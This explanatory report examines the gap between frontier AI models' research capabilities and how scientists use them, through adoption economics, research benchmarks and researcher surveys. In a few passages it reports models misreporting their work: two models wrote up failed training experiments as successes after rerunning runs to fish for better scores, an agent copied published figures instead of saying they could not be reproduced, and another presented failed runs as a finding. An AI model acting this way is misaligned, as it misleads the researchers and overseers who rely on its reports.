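# The gap between what frontier AI models can do and what scientists use them for

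## What the gap is and how adoption is measured

The gap is the difference between what frontier AI models can do in research and what scientists use them for. A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models available at a given date, and newer models take over that position every few months. General-purpose models answer questions in ordinary language and write text and computer code, and the stronger ones can carry out long stretches of research work with little supervision. Scientists have worked with AI models for well over a decade, mostly with small ones that analyse images, but they have had general-purpose models only since the end of 2022, when the company OpenAI released ChatGPT. Many researchers have tried a general-purpose model, but far fewer use the strongest ones for the long, difficult work that those models can now do.

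People in the AI industry call the general form of this gap a capability overhang, though they use the phrase in somewhat different senses. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, applied it to OpenAI's GPT-4 in March 2023, in a passage that Simon Willison quoted on his blog. He meant that at release neither OpenAI nor its partners knew everything the model could do, including harmful uses. Kevin Scott of Microsoft uses it for a deployment problem, in which the systems, economics and habits around the models are not ready to absorb them. OpenAI's *AI for self empowerment* (2026) compares what AI systems can do with "the value most people, businesses, and countries are actually capturing". Value is by far the hardest of these to measure, since a chemist can give a frontier model difficult problems all week and get nothing useful. A simpler definition is the distance between what AI systems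 can do and what people use them for, which leaves open whether that use produces value. All three accounts come from companies that sell AI, and an overhang is convenient for them to report because it attributes the shortfall to customers rather than to the product.

### The parts of the gap

Several things can keep a scientist from making full use of frontier models. She may not have access to a strong model, since AI companies charge more for their strongest models and her university may pay for a middle tier or for nothing at all. She may have access but not know what current models can do, perhaps because she still judges all models by one bad answer from a free model two years ago. Or she may know roughly what the models can do and still not use them, for good or bad reasons.

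Depth of use is how demanding a scientist's delegated work is, and how strong a model and set-up she uses for it. It can differ greatly between two people with the same subscription. One might ask for a better opening sentence, while the other hands over a data set, the code that produced it and a list of checks to run, and lets the model work for an hour. Researchers who test AI models call the second person's skill elicitation, which means using prompts, tools, settings and effort to get a model's best performance. OpenAI reports that its typical "power user" uses seven times as much "thinking power", and so computing, as its typical user. That figure covers ChatGPT's users in general, not scientists, and computing is only a rough proxy for difficulty, but it does show how much variation a simple count of users misses.

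The kind of tool matters as much. A chatbot answers questions that a person types, one turn at a time. A coding agent, such as Anthropic's Claude Code or OpenAI's Codex, writes and runs code and carries out many steps by itself. In one example of the scale, described by Harvard's Faculty of Arts and Sciences, researchers used AI to generate 198,000 lines of code to answer one question in string theory, though the amount of code doesn't show whether the answer was right. A specialised model does one scientific task. AlphaFold, for example, predicts the structures of proteins.

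A biologist who runs AlphaFold every day but has never opened a coding agent can truthfully tell a survey that she uses AI, and such cases are common enough to distort the totals. Epoch AI's *AI adoption and use*, a collection of polls and analyses by a research group that tracks AI, found that 17 per cent of biology preprints, which are papers posted publicly before peer review, acknowledge using a large language model, the type of AI behind chatbots and coding agents. Acknowledgements of specialised tools were slightly more common. Older tools make up an even larger share of use across science. *Science Is Falling Behind the Frontier* (Trišović, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) traced which large pretrained models researchers had used in papers and found that 62 per cent of the uses were of models for images.

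### One laboratory, four figures

Adoption is the share of a group that uses a tool at all, or at a stated frequency. Suppose a laboratory has ten members. Eight have tried a chatbot, four use one every week, two run a coding agent every week, and one uses the strongest tier. Adoption in this laboratory is 80, 40, 20 or 10 per cent, depending on the question. All four figures are correct, but a reporter could use the first to claim that AI use there is widespread, or the last to claim that it is rare.

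A fifth figure, 100 per cent, comes from counting laboratories instead of people, because one user is enough to make a laboratory an adopter. In *Technology Diffusion*, a survey of how economists measure the spread of technologies, Comin and Mestieri (2013) criticise the traditional method for counting a company as an adopter whether one worker has the technology or all of them do. They propose measuring use per head, which is the share of people who use the technology multiplied by the average amount each user does with it. For credit cards, that means transactions per person in the population, not just the share of people who own a card.

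The same calculation works for the laboratory. If its two agent users each delegate 15 tasks a week, the laboratory delegates 0.2 × 15 = 3 tasks per member per week. If the same two delegate 60 each a year later, the figure is 12. Adoption has stayed at 20 per cent while use has quadrupled. Adoption can also overstate progress in closing the gap. If all ten members started using a chatbot to polish emails in a year when the strongest models learned to do a week's analysis unaided, adoption would rise to 100 per cent while the gap grew wider.

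### Why useful tools spread slowly

Economists had worked on lags of this sort long before there were chatbots. Plotted year by year, adoption often traces an S: a slow start, a steep middle, a levelling off. Zvi Griliches (1957), in *Hybrid Corn*, his doctoral thesis at Chicago, described the S with the logistic curve:

P = K / (1 + e^(−(a + bt)))

Here P is the share that has adopted by time t, K is the ceiling at which the share will settle, b sets the speed, a shifts the curve earlier or later, and e is the constant of about 2.718. The share grows at the rate bP(K − P)/K, so growth is slow at first, when there are few adopters, and slow again near the ceiling, when few people are left to adopt. The share takes about 4.4/b years to rise from a tenth of the ceiling to nine tenths.

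Griliches studied hybrid corn, which breeders make by crossing inbred parent lines and which yielded some 15 to 20 per cent more than older varieties. In Iowa it went from 6 per cent of the corn acreage in 1935 to 90 per cent in 1940. Griliches estimated b there at 1.02, which means the main climb took a little over four years. In Alabama b was 0.51, so the climb took twice as long. It also began about twelve years later and was heading for a ceiling of 80 per cent. *Hybrid Corn and the Economics of Innovation* (Griliches, 1960) traces all three differences largely to profit. Breeders had to develop hybrids separately for each locality and started where the market was biggest, so the South had few good ones before the middle 1940s. Where yields were high and farms large, the same percentage gain was worth more money, and farmers adopted hybrids faster. In the dry western parts of Kansas,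 Nebraska and South Dakota, the share stopped at 30 to 60 per cent because the seed was not profitable on poor land. Even in Iowa, almost all farmers tried it on a small part of their land before planting more.

Electricity was adopted slowly, as the economic historian Paul David described in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990), quoted at length in Pethokoukis (2023), *The dynamo, the computer, and ChatGPT*. In 1900, two decades after Edison's lamp, 3 per cent of homes had electric light, and electric motors supplied under 5 per cent of the power that drove factory machinery. David argued that owners kept their steam and water plants because they still ran and scrapping them did not pay. Many who did buy motors added them to the old system, in which one engine turned long shafts that drove groups of machines. In the 1920s, according to David and Wright (1999), *General Purpose Technologies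 and Surges in Productivity*, firms built new plants with a motor on each machine, which let them arrange the work on a single storey in the order the materials moved. Electricity's share of factory power rose from just over 50 per cent in 1919 to nearly 80 per cent in 1929. Manufacturing productivity grew by more than five per cent a year, after some thirty years of growth below one per cent. David and Wright do not attribute this to electricity alone, and give equal attention to a sharp rise in wages after mass immigration from Europe ended.

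Ignorance explains only part of either lag, and how large a part is disputed. David (2003), in *Zvi Griliches on Diffusion, Lags and Productivity Growth*, sets out two accounts. In the first, news of a good tool spreads by contact. Users meet non-users at random and convert some of them, which produces a logistic adoption curve. In the second, everyone knows about the tool, but it is not yet profitable for everyone. David's example was the mechanical reaper, which suited farms with a lot of wheat. Smaller farms adopted it only once the costs of labour and machinery had shifted in its favour and its maker had improved the design. Until then, their owners were what David calls "rational non-adopters". He applies the same argument to hybrid corn, since the seed needed fertiliser, more water, weed control and money in hand in case the harvest failed.

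Adoption can follow the same S-shaped curve under either account, so the curve's shape does not show which one is true. If scientists are slow to adopt because they haven't heard what the models can do, then talks, demonstrations and enthusiastic colleagues should help. If a frontier model is not yet worth using for a given kind of work, because the data are in a format it cannot read or because checking its output takes longer than doing the job, talks will help very little. A scientist doing that work is in the position of an Alabama farmer in 1940, and Griliches warned against blaming southern farmers for being slow to plant seed that nobody had yet bred for them.

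The history of earlier technologies applies only partly to AI. Trying a chatbot costs almost nothing and doesn't require rebuilding a factory. But moving from adding a model to existing habits to rearranging the work around it does resemble the adoption of the dynamo, and it takes time and some nerve. Frontier models also change faster than hybrid seed did. Comin and Mestieri report a test of the logistic curve on thousands of cases, each covering one technology in one country, with measures that include how intensively people use the technology. The curve fitted badly in 53 per cent of cases, most often because the ceiling kept rising. Frontier models probably belong in that group. An S-curve drawn through today's figures for scientists would be a poor guide to whether or when they will catch up.

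### Kinds of evidence

Measuring the gap requires knowing who uses what, and surveys, traces in papers and company records give very different figures. Surveys reach people who never publish anything about their use, and can cover non-use and its reasons. But they rely on memory and honesty, and are open to selection bias, the distortion that arises when the people studied differ from those who were not, for example because enthusiasts are more likely to reply. Traces are the marks that AI use leaves in papers and code. They cover hundreds of thousands of documents, but miss whatever authors leave out. Times Higher Education's *Fear of stigma blamed as 0.1 per cent of papers declare AI* (2026) reports that Peking University researchers found an admission in only one in 40 of the papers they suspected of AI writing. Traces can also overstate adoption. Trišović and colleagues calculate that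 counting papers which cite an AI model, instead of papers which use one, does so by 160 per cent. Usage records are an AI company's own data on what its users ask, usually sorted by software. They come closest to showing depth of use, but they leave out non-users and rival products, and the company chooses what to publish. In the invented laboratory, a survey might find eight users, a search of the group's papers none, and one company's records two busy accounts with no sign of the other eight people. Interviews can explain why those eight hold back, but an interviewer only has time to meet a few people. Finding out whether the tool improves anyone's research takes an experiment, in which researchers give it to some scientists at random and compare them with the rest.

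## Tests of what AI models can do in research

Tests of AI models on research work differ most in how the testers decide whether a result is good. They can check it with a computer program, measure it in a laboratory, or ask an expert to judge it. Most of the models tested come from Anthropic, which sells its Claude models under names such as Opus and Fable, and OpenAI, which numbers its GPT models. A higher number means a newer model. Many of the tests used models that the companies have since replaced.

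### Mathematics

Mathematics has the strictest check. In a proof-checking language such as Lean, a program verifies that every line of a proof follows from what came before, however long the proof is. In October 2026 OpenAI's models proved that quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force, is mathematically well defined in four dimensions. Lean cannot check whether a proof's definitions describe the intended physics, so people still have to read them. Linford (2026) reports in *OpenAI's Yang-Mills proof makes checking the scarce work* that physicists appointed by OpenAI affirmed the Lean version in November. OpenAI had not yet released the 1,147-page version written for human readers.

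The same month, Anthropic released Fable 5.2 on all its paid plans. The model produced a machine-checkable proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours, according to *Anthropic opens Fable 5.2 as checkable proof reshapes trust* (Linford, 2026). Andrew Wiles had proved the theorem in the 1990s, so the achievement was turning a famously long argument into a form that a computer can verify. A mathematician with an ordinary subscription can use the model, though 30 hours of its work probably costs more than the subscription covers.

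### Reproducing social science

Social scientists often publish the data and code behind a paper, but few people have time for the basic check of rerunning the code to see whether it produces the same numbers. In *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings*, Alizadeh, Mosleh and colleagues (2026) tested whether coding agents can do it. Their benchmark, SocSci-Repro-Bench, has 221 tasks from 54 papers in political science, sociology, psychology and communication. They kept only results that came out identical when they ran the code three times by hand, plus ten tasks that could not be reproduced because data or code was missing. The agents worked without web search or human help.

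Claude Code, running Opus 4.6, got 93.4 per cent of the tasks right, and OpenAI's Codex, running GPT-5.3-Codex, got 62.1 per cent. Claude Code got every task right for 78.0 per cent of the papers, and Codex did so for 35.8 per cent. Many of Codex's failures came before it ran any statistics. Old replication files often need software packages that are missing, or point to a folder on the author's own computer. Claude Code got past all of these problems, but Codex produced no answer on 17.8 per cent of the tasks. In 2024 the best agent scored 19 per cent on the hardest tier of CORE-Bench, a similar test that also covers computer science and medicine.

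The agents' scores probably do not come from remembering the published papers. Both agents did about as well on papers that came out after their training data ended, and Claude Code could identify the title, authors, journal and year of only 11 per cent of the papers from the anonymised files. But when Alizadeh and colleagues added the published paper to the files, Claude Code's score on the ten impossible tasks fell from 100 to 63.3 per cent. It tended to copy the number from the paper when it should have reported that the number could not be reproduced. A scientist would naturally provide the paper along with the data, but doing so makes the check less trustworthy.

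Reproducing a finding is also easier than replicating it, which means testing the claim again on new data. The 93 per cent score is for reproduction and does not measure replication. *ReplicatorBench* (2026) covers 39 replication cases from the social and behavioural sciences and, as in real life, does not supply the new data.

### Proteins and chemical analysis

A protein binder attaches tightly to a chosen target molecule, and finding one is an early step in designing many drugs. It has historically taken a specialist weeks or months per target, according to Anthropic's *How Claude is accelerating protein design and analytical chemistry* (August 2026). Anthropic had two Claude models, Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview, design small binders from scratch. Two outside companies, Adaptyv Bio and Twist Bioscience, made the proteins and measured whether they attached. Claude found binders for 14 of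 15 targets. A 16th target was left out because it clumped together and gave no usable measurement, according to Vonk (2026), *Claude designed proteins that worked in a real lab*.

Adaptyv reported 354 binders among 1,320 designs (27 per cent) in a post quoted in *Has Anthropic solved the peptide-binder design problem?* (Wilke, 2026). It also produced 95 per cent of the designs as actual proteins, matching the best rate from one of its competitions, in which hundreds of expert designers took part.

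How much Claude contributed to this is debatable. Horsman (2026), in *Claude Definitely Didn't Solve Protein Design. That's Kind of the Point*, points out that Claude ran specialised models that protein designers already use routinely. It also had a prompt of about 30,000 tokens (roughly 20,000 words) on how to run a design campaign, including which tools to use, which scores to trust and which failures to expect. The main run took 12,500 hours on Nvidia H100 AI chips, and Horsman guesses that the laboratory tests cost another $100,000 or more. He still thinks the result matters, because somebody who isn't a protein designer can now direct all those tools in ordinary language, and Anthropic has published the prompt.

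Anthropic's *How Claude is uplifting biomolecular modeling* (2026) says that the vast majority of protein designers could not afford the $10,000 of computing per target that its test allowed. Anthropic then had Claude rewrite the code of more than 30 open biology models, which made them about four times faster on average, so the computing should cost less.

OpenAI followed in November with results for GPT-6.2. *OpenAI protein designs cross a threshold from prompt to lab* (Linford, 2026) reports that 35 of the 322 proteins whose shapes the model had designed, or 11 per cent, attached to their targets. Comparing this with Claude's 27 per cent would mean little unless the targets and methods were the same.

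The chemistry test was closer to daily laboratory work. Anthropic gave Opus 5, a model that anyone can buy, readings from nuclear magnetic resonance (NMR) and liquid chromatography with mass spectrometry (LC-MS). Chemists use these methods to confirm that they made the intended compound and that it is pure. According to Constantin (2026), *Anthropic says Claude designed working protein binders*, Opus 5 did the analysis in minutes. A chemist usually knows which compound she was trying to make, so she can check the answer against it.

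### Research on AI itself

Most AI research is done entirely on a computer, which makes it a convenient field for tests. Models' capabilities in this field are improving fast and becoming harder to measure, according to *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, a report from the evaluation group METR (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026).

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured one part of what researchers call taste, the ability to design experiments and draw the right conclusions from them. It used eight tasks, such as choosing training data or making a model resist hostile prompts. The 24 experts who attempted the tasks had recently worked at places such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Oxford. At least two experts attempted each task, and the best of their attempts became the standard for it. Experts and models only described the experiments they wanted, and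 the same separate coding agent ran them for everyone, so a model gained no advantage from programming faster. Each attempt had 40 hours of computing on one H100.

They compared computing time:

compute multiplier = (expert's hours to reach score s) / (model's hours to reach score s)

The multiplier is the time an expert took to reach the lower of the expert's and the model's final scores, divided by the time the model took to reach it. If the expert needed all 40 hours to reach a score that the model passed after 20, the multiplier is 2. Opus 5.5 averaged 2.3, with a wide 95 per cent confidence interval (1.15 to 4.37) because results varied greatly between tasks. An attempt by Opus 5.5 cost $282 on average, and an expert's cost $9,123 including pay. The multiplier for the best models has doubled about every three months since December 2025. The quality of the final result, regardless of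 speed, has doubled only every 14.6 months.

The experts kept some advantages. The strongest of them first measured how much results varied when they repeated the same run, and later ignored any improvement smaller than that. Fable 5.1 rarely repeated a run. Jaffe and Sherburn also tried hiding the scores on four tasks, so the models had to judge their own progress. The multiplier of Opus 5.0 fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and that of the older Opus 4.5 from 0.14 to 0.057. With only four tasks, these drops could be due to chance, and the comparison puts the models at a disadvantage because the experts had worked with scores. Jaffe and Sherburn classified 540 of the models' submissions and found no component that was new to the literature in any of them, or in any of the experts' submissions.

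*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an Epoch AI test that did require a new idea. Epoch gave GPT-5.6 Sol and Fable 5 3,000 hours of chip time each to invent a training method. It compared the results with a recent method by human researchers, in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. Neither model had seen the paper on that method. Sol achieved 15 per cent of the human method's gain, after an adjustment for how much its version slowed training, and Fable 5 failed to improve on the starting point. Both models nevertheless wrote up their work as if it had succeeded. They had rerun near-identical training until luck produced a better score, which Fable 5 described in its own working as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Newer models whose training data probably included the paper did better but still fell short of the human method, so coming up with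 the idea was only part of the difficulty. The comparison was demanding, because Epoch chose a method that had worked, and most human attempts at new training methods presumably fail too.

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave an agent running Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The agent worked on each question for six days, with $3,000 to spend on the model and more for experiments. The researchers who had written the original papers then reviewed the agent's papers as they would conference submissions. They gave one a two and the other a one on a scale from one to six.

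The agents did all the engineering. They read the literature, repaired rented machines that kept crashing and ran hundreds of experiments. Nine of the eleven collaborators who made a prediction had expected them to get stuck in errors. The agents' first hypotheses resembled the authors' own, but they dropped their most ambitious ideas after quick tests on small or artificial data sets. One had planned 42 hours of exploration and settled on an approach after five hours. Both finished with more than half of their model budget unspent, and answered bad reviews by adding caveats instead of changing their approach. When Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the projects with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, the agent failed in nearly all the same ways.

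Two questions are a small sample, and the reviewers, who had already answered the same questions in their own way, knew that an AI had written the papers. Conference reviewing is also inconsistent. When NeurIPS had two committees judge the same papers, the results implied that about half of the accepted papers would be rejected if reviewed again. Such inconsistency can lead to a borderline paper being rejected, but neither of these two was close to borderline.

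### Office work at a research group

Epoch AI has also tested models on its own staff's work, such as planning research projects, analysing data and designing graphics. In October it gave six models 11 tasks (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*) and marked their work by the standard it applies to employees. The two best models, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65 per cent of the requirements on average (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). Epoch would have rejected or sent back all of the models' work.

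The models did better at coding and data analysis than at tasks that needed judgement. In one pilot experiment, Astra gave the models it was studying so little room to answer that 22 per cent of the runs returned nothing, and it then presented these failures as a finding about the models. Fable 5.1 usually made a basic chart correctly on the first try, so Epoch removed that task from the test and now partly automates it. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested those two models and four others in November, and again none met the employee standard.

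### Why checkable work goes better

The models do best where right answers are easy to recognise, partly because people can then test several attempts and keep the ones that work. If 27 per cent of Claude's designs bind, a laboratory that tests ten of them has a chance of 1 − 0.73^10, about 96 per cent, of finding at least one binder. This calculation assumes that all targets are equally hard, which they are not, but a tool that fails three times in four can still be excellent if an instrument can identify the failures. If a quarter of the papers an agent wrote were good, a professor would have to read four of them closely, on average, to find a good one, and she might not recognise it.

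Checkable problems are also better for training models. Developers can let a model attempt such a problem thousands of times and reward the attempts that succeed, but nobody has an equally reliable score for whether a research question is worth asking. Anthropic tried to build a score like this for AI safety, using 92 pairs of research proposals and an answer key based on experienced researchers' preferences. Anthropic estimates that other researchers agree with the key 77 per cent of the time. Fable 5, at its highest effort, agreed with it 60 per cent of the time, compared with the 50 per cent expected from guessing.

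In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) see a "growing chasm" between verifiable and open-ended tasks. They argue that most tests of whether AI can automate AI research use tasks where success is easy to verify, so rapid progress on them is a poor guide to the rest of research. They expect capabilities to keep improving quickly, but think that how soon AI has effects will depend on how fast people and organisations change. For example, AI may well speed up drug discovery while clinical trials still take years, and they want researchers to ask how to make the trials faster.

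All three also worked on the study by Kirgis and colleagues, which they cite as their evidence on open-ended work. The tests show a large gap, but the evidence that it is growing is weaker. To show growth, researchers would have to run the same open-ended test on successive generations of models, and Kirgis and colleagues have only begun to do this. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scores, an older and a newer Claude model lost about the same proportion of their efficiency, which suggests a constant handicap rather than a growing one. Epoch's results also point to improvement on messy work. When one of its researchers tried to automate his own job in February, the models failed every task. They also failed a different set of tasks in October, but the best model met two thirds of the requirements.

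In the study by Kirgis and colleagues, each agent could send its draft to a second AI reviewer that saw only the finished paper. In about fifteen rounds, this reviewer never recommended acceptance, and it raised many of the complaints that the human reviewers made later. If AI reviews can tell good research from bad, developers could use them to train models, and some open-ended work would become checkable. But both papers were bad, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have reached the same verdicts.

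### How much of the gap is unused capability

No study measures how much of the gap is capability that scientists leave unused and how much is capability that fails in ordinary work, and the split would differ from task to task. A rough calculation shows when delegating a task to a model saves time. Suppose a job takes a scientist D hours by hand and a model gets it right with probability p. Describing the job and checking the result takes her c hours, and if the result is wrong she does the job by hand after all. Delegating then takes her c + (1 − p)D hours on average, so it saves time whenever c is less than pD. Claude Code reproduced 78 per cent of whole papers. At that rate, delegating a reproduction that takes eight hours by hand saves time if describing and checking it take less than about six. For whole papers like those Kirgis and colleagues commissioned, p is close to zero, so delegating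 would save almost no time even if checking were quick.

By this reckoning, most of the gap in checkable work is capability that scientists aren't using. A scientist who still writes her own routine analysis code, or reruns other people's by hand, could give most of that work to products now on sale. Published scores mostly understate what these products can do, because the models have improved since those tests. Protein design is a partial exception, because a laboratory that can't spend thousands of dollars on computing per target can buy only some of what Anthropic demonstrated.

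Scientists give up very little by keeping tasks such as choosing the question, deciding when a negative result is convincing and judging whether a finding matters. Work like Epoch's 65 per cent falls between these tasks and the ones worth delegating. The model produces a usable but flawed draft, and the time saved depends on how long the repairs take. Repairs can be quick if the person knows what good work looks like. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026) describes having Fable 5.2 build a website that reconstructs a notoriously hard literature course taught by the poet W. H. Auden in 1941. He thought it would have taken people months, and he found no major errors. The first version was dull and the second childish. The model made each repair in minutes, but it didn't notice these problems until he pointed them out.

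Few research projects are open-ended throughout. The agents that wrote two bad papers also did weeks of competent engineering, and a researcher who made the decisions herself could have used nearly all of it. Unused capability is therefore probably the larger part of the gap for scientists who work mostly with code and data. It is a smaller part for those who work mostly at the bench or in the field, because these tests cover much less of what they do.

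## Surveys of how many researchers use AI, by field and career stage

Surveys since the autumn of 2025 have put the share of researchers who use AI at 23, 58, 85 and 97 per cent. The figures vary this much because the surveys asked different questions of different people, and most of the organisations behind them sell journals, editing or AI to researchers. Comparing only similar questions narrows the range considerably. Most researchers now use some form of AI at least occasionally, between about a quarter and a half use it daily, and far fewer regularly use coding agents.

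### How often researchers use AI

Springer Nature ran the largest survey in March 2026 with Fudan University and the Shanghai Academy of AI for Science, and received 10,480 responses from 117 countries and 12 disciplines. According to its press release, *Early-career researchers lead shift towards AI-first discovery in research workflows* (2026), nearly half of respondents frequently use AI to gather information and to edit. Fewer use it to review papers or to decide where to submit them. General-purpose models made up 75.9 per cent of the tools respondents mentioned. Only 11 per cent said their institution pays for the AI tool they mainly use. Most use free tools or pay for their own, so many frequent users are probably not using the strongest models.

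The journal Nature polled its readers a few months later. Of the 1,907 scientists who responded, 25 per cent use AI tools in their research every day, 26 per cent weekly and 15 per cent monthly, while 34 per cent never do. The question covered AI of any kind, including specialised models, which respondents tended to prefer to general-purpose ones. Irene Kaplow, a computational biologist whom Nature interviewed, often uses AlphaGenome, which predicts the effects of genetic mutations.

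Other estimates of daily use are higher. HSE University in Moscow surveyed about 1,200 scientists in Russia and found that 85 per cent use AI, according to Российская газета's *Около 85% ученых применяют искусственный интеллект в своей работе* (2026). The newspaper also reports that 68 per cent use generative services at least weekly, including 35 per cent daily, and that another 32 per cent also use them. Since 68 and 32 add up to 100, these are apparently shares of AI users, not of all scientists. Daily users would then be about 30 per cent of the sample (0.85 × 0.35), close to Nature's figure. *AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026) reports that nearly half of more than 600 scientists use some form of AI every day. Most of that team work for Google, which sells the Gemini models.

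Small differences in wording change the totals substantially. A Springer Nature survey of 3,825 researchers, published in December 2025, found that about 23 per cent used AI tools to search for scientific content, according to the Kharkiv Polytechnic Institute library's *Report on the Use of Artificial Intelligence by Researchers from Springer Nature*. The publisher's figure for the looser phrase "information gathering" was about twice as high in March. *Generative AI in Sociological Research* (Alvero, Stoltz and colleagues, 2025) cites two surveys from 2024 whose results differ even more. The publisher Wiley found that 81 per cent of researchers had used ChatGPT, while a survey of economists with doctorates at European central banks found that fewer than half were using any generative AI tool.

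How often researchers use AI is also a poor guide to how well they use it, which hardly any survey measures. One that did was an anonymous survey in June 2024, to which Marina Chugunova and colleagues invited every employee of two large German research organisations, the Max Planck Society and the Fraunhofer Society. They analysed 6,215 complete responses from researchers in a paper for the journal *Research Policy*. *Who Uses Artificial Intelligence in Research* (2025), from the Max Planck Institute for Innovation and Competition, reports that 25.9 per cent used AI tools at least daily and 22.2 per cent never used them for work. The survey also showed respondents a picture of a visual phenomenon and asked them to write a prompt that would get a language model to identify it. The team ran each prompt ten times and passed it if at least one run gave the right answer or suggested uploading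 the picture. Only 21 per cent of the researchers passed, though those with training in prompting did much better. The models of 2024 were more sensitive to wording than today's, so the result is best treated as historical, but it does show that a daily user could still be bad at prompting.

### How fast use has grown

Elsevier, another large publisher, has asked researchers nearly the same question twice, which gives a rough measure of how fast AI use is growing. Early in 2024 it asked researchers and clinicians whether they had used "an AI (including GenAI) product or an AI feature" of something they used regularly. *The current AI landscape* reports that 37 per cent of the researchers had used AI for a work-related purpose. In *Researcher of the Future* (2025) the share was 58 per cent, a rise of 21 points in a little over a year and a half.

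Elsevier's 2024 and 2025 figures are not fully comparable. The 2024 percentages leave out the 4 per cent of respondents who had not heard of AI, but including them would lower the 37 per cent figure only to about 36. A change in the mix of countries could matter more, because Elsevier put use in China at nearly 70 per cent in *Shaping the researcher of the future*, and a sample with more Chinese researchers would produce a higher total. *Researcher of the Future* reports that Elsevier emailed invitations for the 2025 survey in August and September, received 3,234 responses and weighted them by geography. The 2025 figure also counts anyone who has ever used AI for work, though Elsevier described them as researchers who "now use" it in its announcement, *Elsevier's global survey of 3,000 researchers reveals less than half have time* (2025).

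Wiley repeated its survey in 2024 and again in August 2025, when 2,430 researchers took part. *AI Adoption Jumps to 84% Among Researchers* reports that the share of researchers using AI tools for any purpose rose from 57 to 84 per cent, and the share using them for research and publication rose from 45 to 62 per cent.

The logistic curve that Griliches fitted to hybrid corn offers a way to compare these speeds. If the ceiling is 100 per cent, two measurements P₁ and P₂, taken t years apart, give the speed b:

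b = [ln(P₂ / (1 − P₂)) − ln(P₁ / (1 − P₁))] / t

Here ln is the natural logarithm. Elsevier's figures for work give a b of a little over 0.5. Wiley's figures give 0.5 to 0.7 for research and publication, depending on when in 2024 the first measurement falls, and 1.0 to 1.4 for use of any kind. For hybrid corn, b was 0.51 among Alabama's farmers and 1.02 among Iowa's. This suggests that researchers took up AI in general at least as fast as Iowa's farmers took up hybrid corn, but took it into their research at closer to Alabama's pace. Each curve is based on only two points, so these estimates are rough, and they don't show where use will stop.

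Oxford University Press found in 2024 that 76 per cent of more than 2,300 researchers used some form of AI in their research, with machine translation and chatbots the most popular, according to Times Higher Education's *‘Use of AI in research widespread but distrust still high’* (2024). When it surveyed researchers again for a September 2026 report, 85 per cent in science, technology and medicine used AI at all, as did 82 per cent in the social sciences and 65 per cent in the arts and humanities. The overall share must lie between 65 and 85 per cent, so it rose by at most nine points in more than two years. Translation software was already common in 2024, so a definition of AI use that includes it left little room for growth.

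Nature's polls give no usable estimate of how fast researchers are adopting AI. The September 2023 poll drew more than 1,600 researchers and asked, among other things, how useful they expected AI tools to become in their fields, according to Library Learning Space (2023), a news site for librarians. In 2025 Nature asked 5,000 researchers about using AI to prepare manuscripts, and relatively few said they did (Library Learning Space, 2025). Nature's comparison of its 2026 and 2023 polls covers worries such as misinformation and job losses, not rates of use. Comparing its 2026 figure for daily use (25 per cent) with the German one from 2024 (25.9 per cent) would suggest no growth, which is implausible. The two samples also differ, since the German figure comes from staff of two well-funded research organisations and Nature's comes from people who chose to answer a poll.

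### Coding agents in the social sciences

The figures so far give little information about how deeply researchers use AI. Anthropic's *Coding agents in the social sciences* (2026) reports a survey of 1,260 quantitative social scientists, conducted in late February and March 2026, that asked separately about coding agents. Economics, political science and sociology each supplied about a fifth of the sample, and management and psychology slightly less. About 40 per cent of respondents were full or associate professors, 25 per cent assistant professors and 30 per cent doctoral students.

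Anthropic first asked, "Have you previously used genAI models to aid your research process?" and 81 per cent said yes. It then asked whether they "regularly (more than once a week)" used an AI coding assistant from the command line, where programmers type instructions as text. Anyone who said yes had to confirm using Codex, Claude Code, Google's Antigravity or Cursor. Only 20 per cent met both conditions, about one in four of those who had used AI in research. Of this group, 86 per cent used Claude Code and 31 per cent used Codex.

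The 81 per cent includes anyone who used ChatGPT even once in 2023, while the 20 per cent includes only those who ran an agent every week, so part of the gap is between trying AI and using it regularly. Anthropic also missed people who used agents only through desktop apps, which had barely come out. But a much broader question gave a similar result. In Oxford University Press's 2026 survey, three quarters of researchers had not used any agentic AI (AI that carries out several steps by itself) in the past year, according to Research Agenda's *AI and the research system* (2026).

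Agent users and other AI users mostly use AI for the same things. The most common use in both groups was writing code to analyse data, reported by 97 per cent of agent users and 77 per cent of the others. Editing prose came next, followed by advice on methods and background on earlier research. Only a third of all AI users had ever used it to draft prose, and drafting was common only among economists and management researchers. Alvero and colleagues found that sociologists, by contrast, mainly used AI for help with writing. Their sample included many people who do no quantitative work, but even among the computational sociologists only about a fifth used generative AI to write code.

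Anthropic also asked respondents to rate, from 1 to 10, how far they expected AI to make social scientists more productive at writing publishable papers and to make the social sciences better. On productivity, 88 per cent answered above 5, and half answered 8 or more. Seventy per cent gave a lower score for improving the social sciences than for productivity. Agent users were more optimistic about productivity than other respondents.

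### Who answers a survey

How far selection bias distorts a survey of AI use depends on how much more readily users reply than non-users. Suppose that a share u of all researchers use a tool, and that users are r times as likely to reply as non-users. The survey will find a share s:

s = ru / (ru + 1 − u)

Solving the formula for the true share gives u = s / (s + r(1 − s)). Nobody knows r for any of these surveys. If coding-agent users were twice as likely as other people to answer Anthropic's email (r = 2), the true share of agent users would be 11 per cent instead of 20. If people who had tried AI were twice as likely to answer as those who hadn't, the true share who had tried it would be 68 per cent instead of 81.

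Anthropic recruited its respondents for a study that offered access to Claude Max, one of its paid subscriptions. The offer appeals to researchers who are curious about AI or already pay for it, but not to those who want to avoid it. Anthropic says that its respondents are probably heavier users and more optimistic than the people who did not reply. They did resemble an earlier sample who had received a more generic invitation, so the offer may not have distorted the results much. But people who ignore every email about AI would be missing from both samples. The offer may also have attracted people who already liked Claude, which would inflate Claude Code's lead over Codex.

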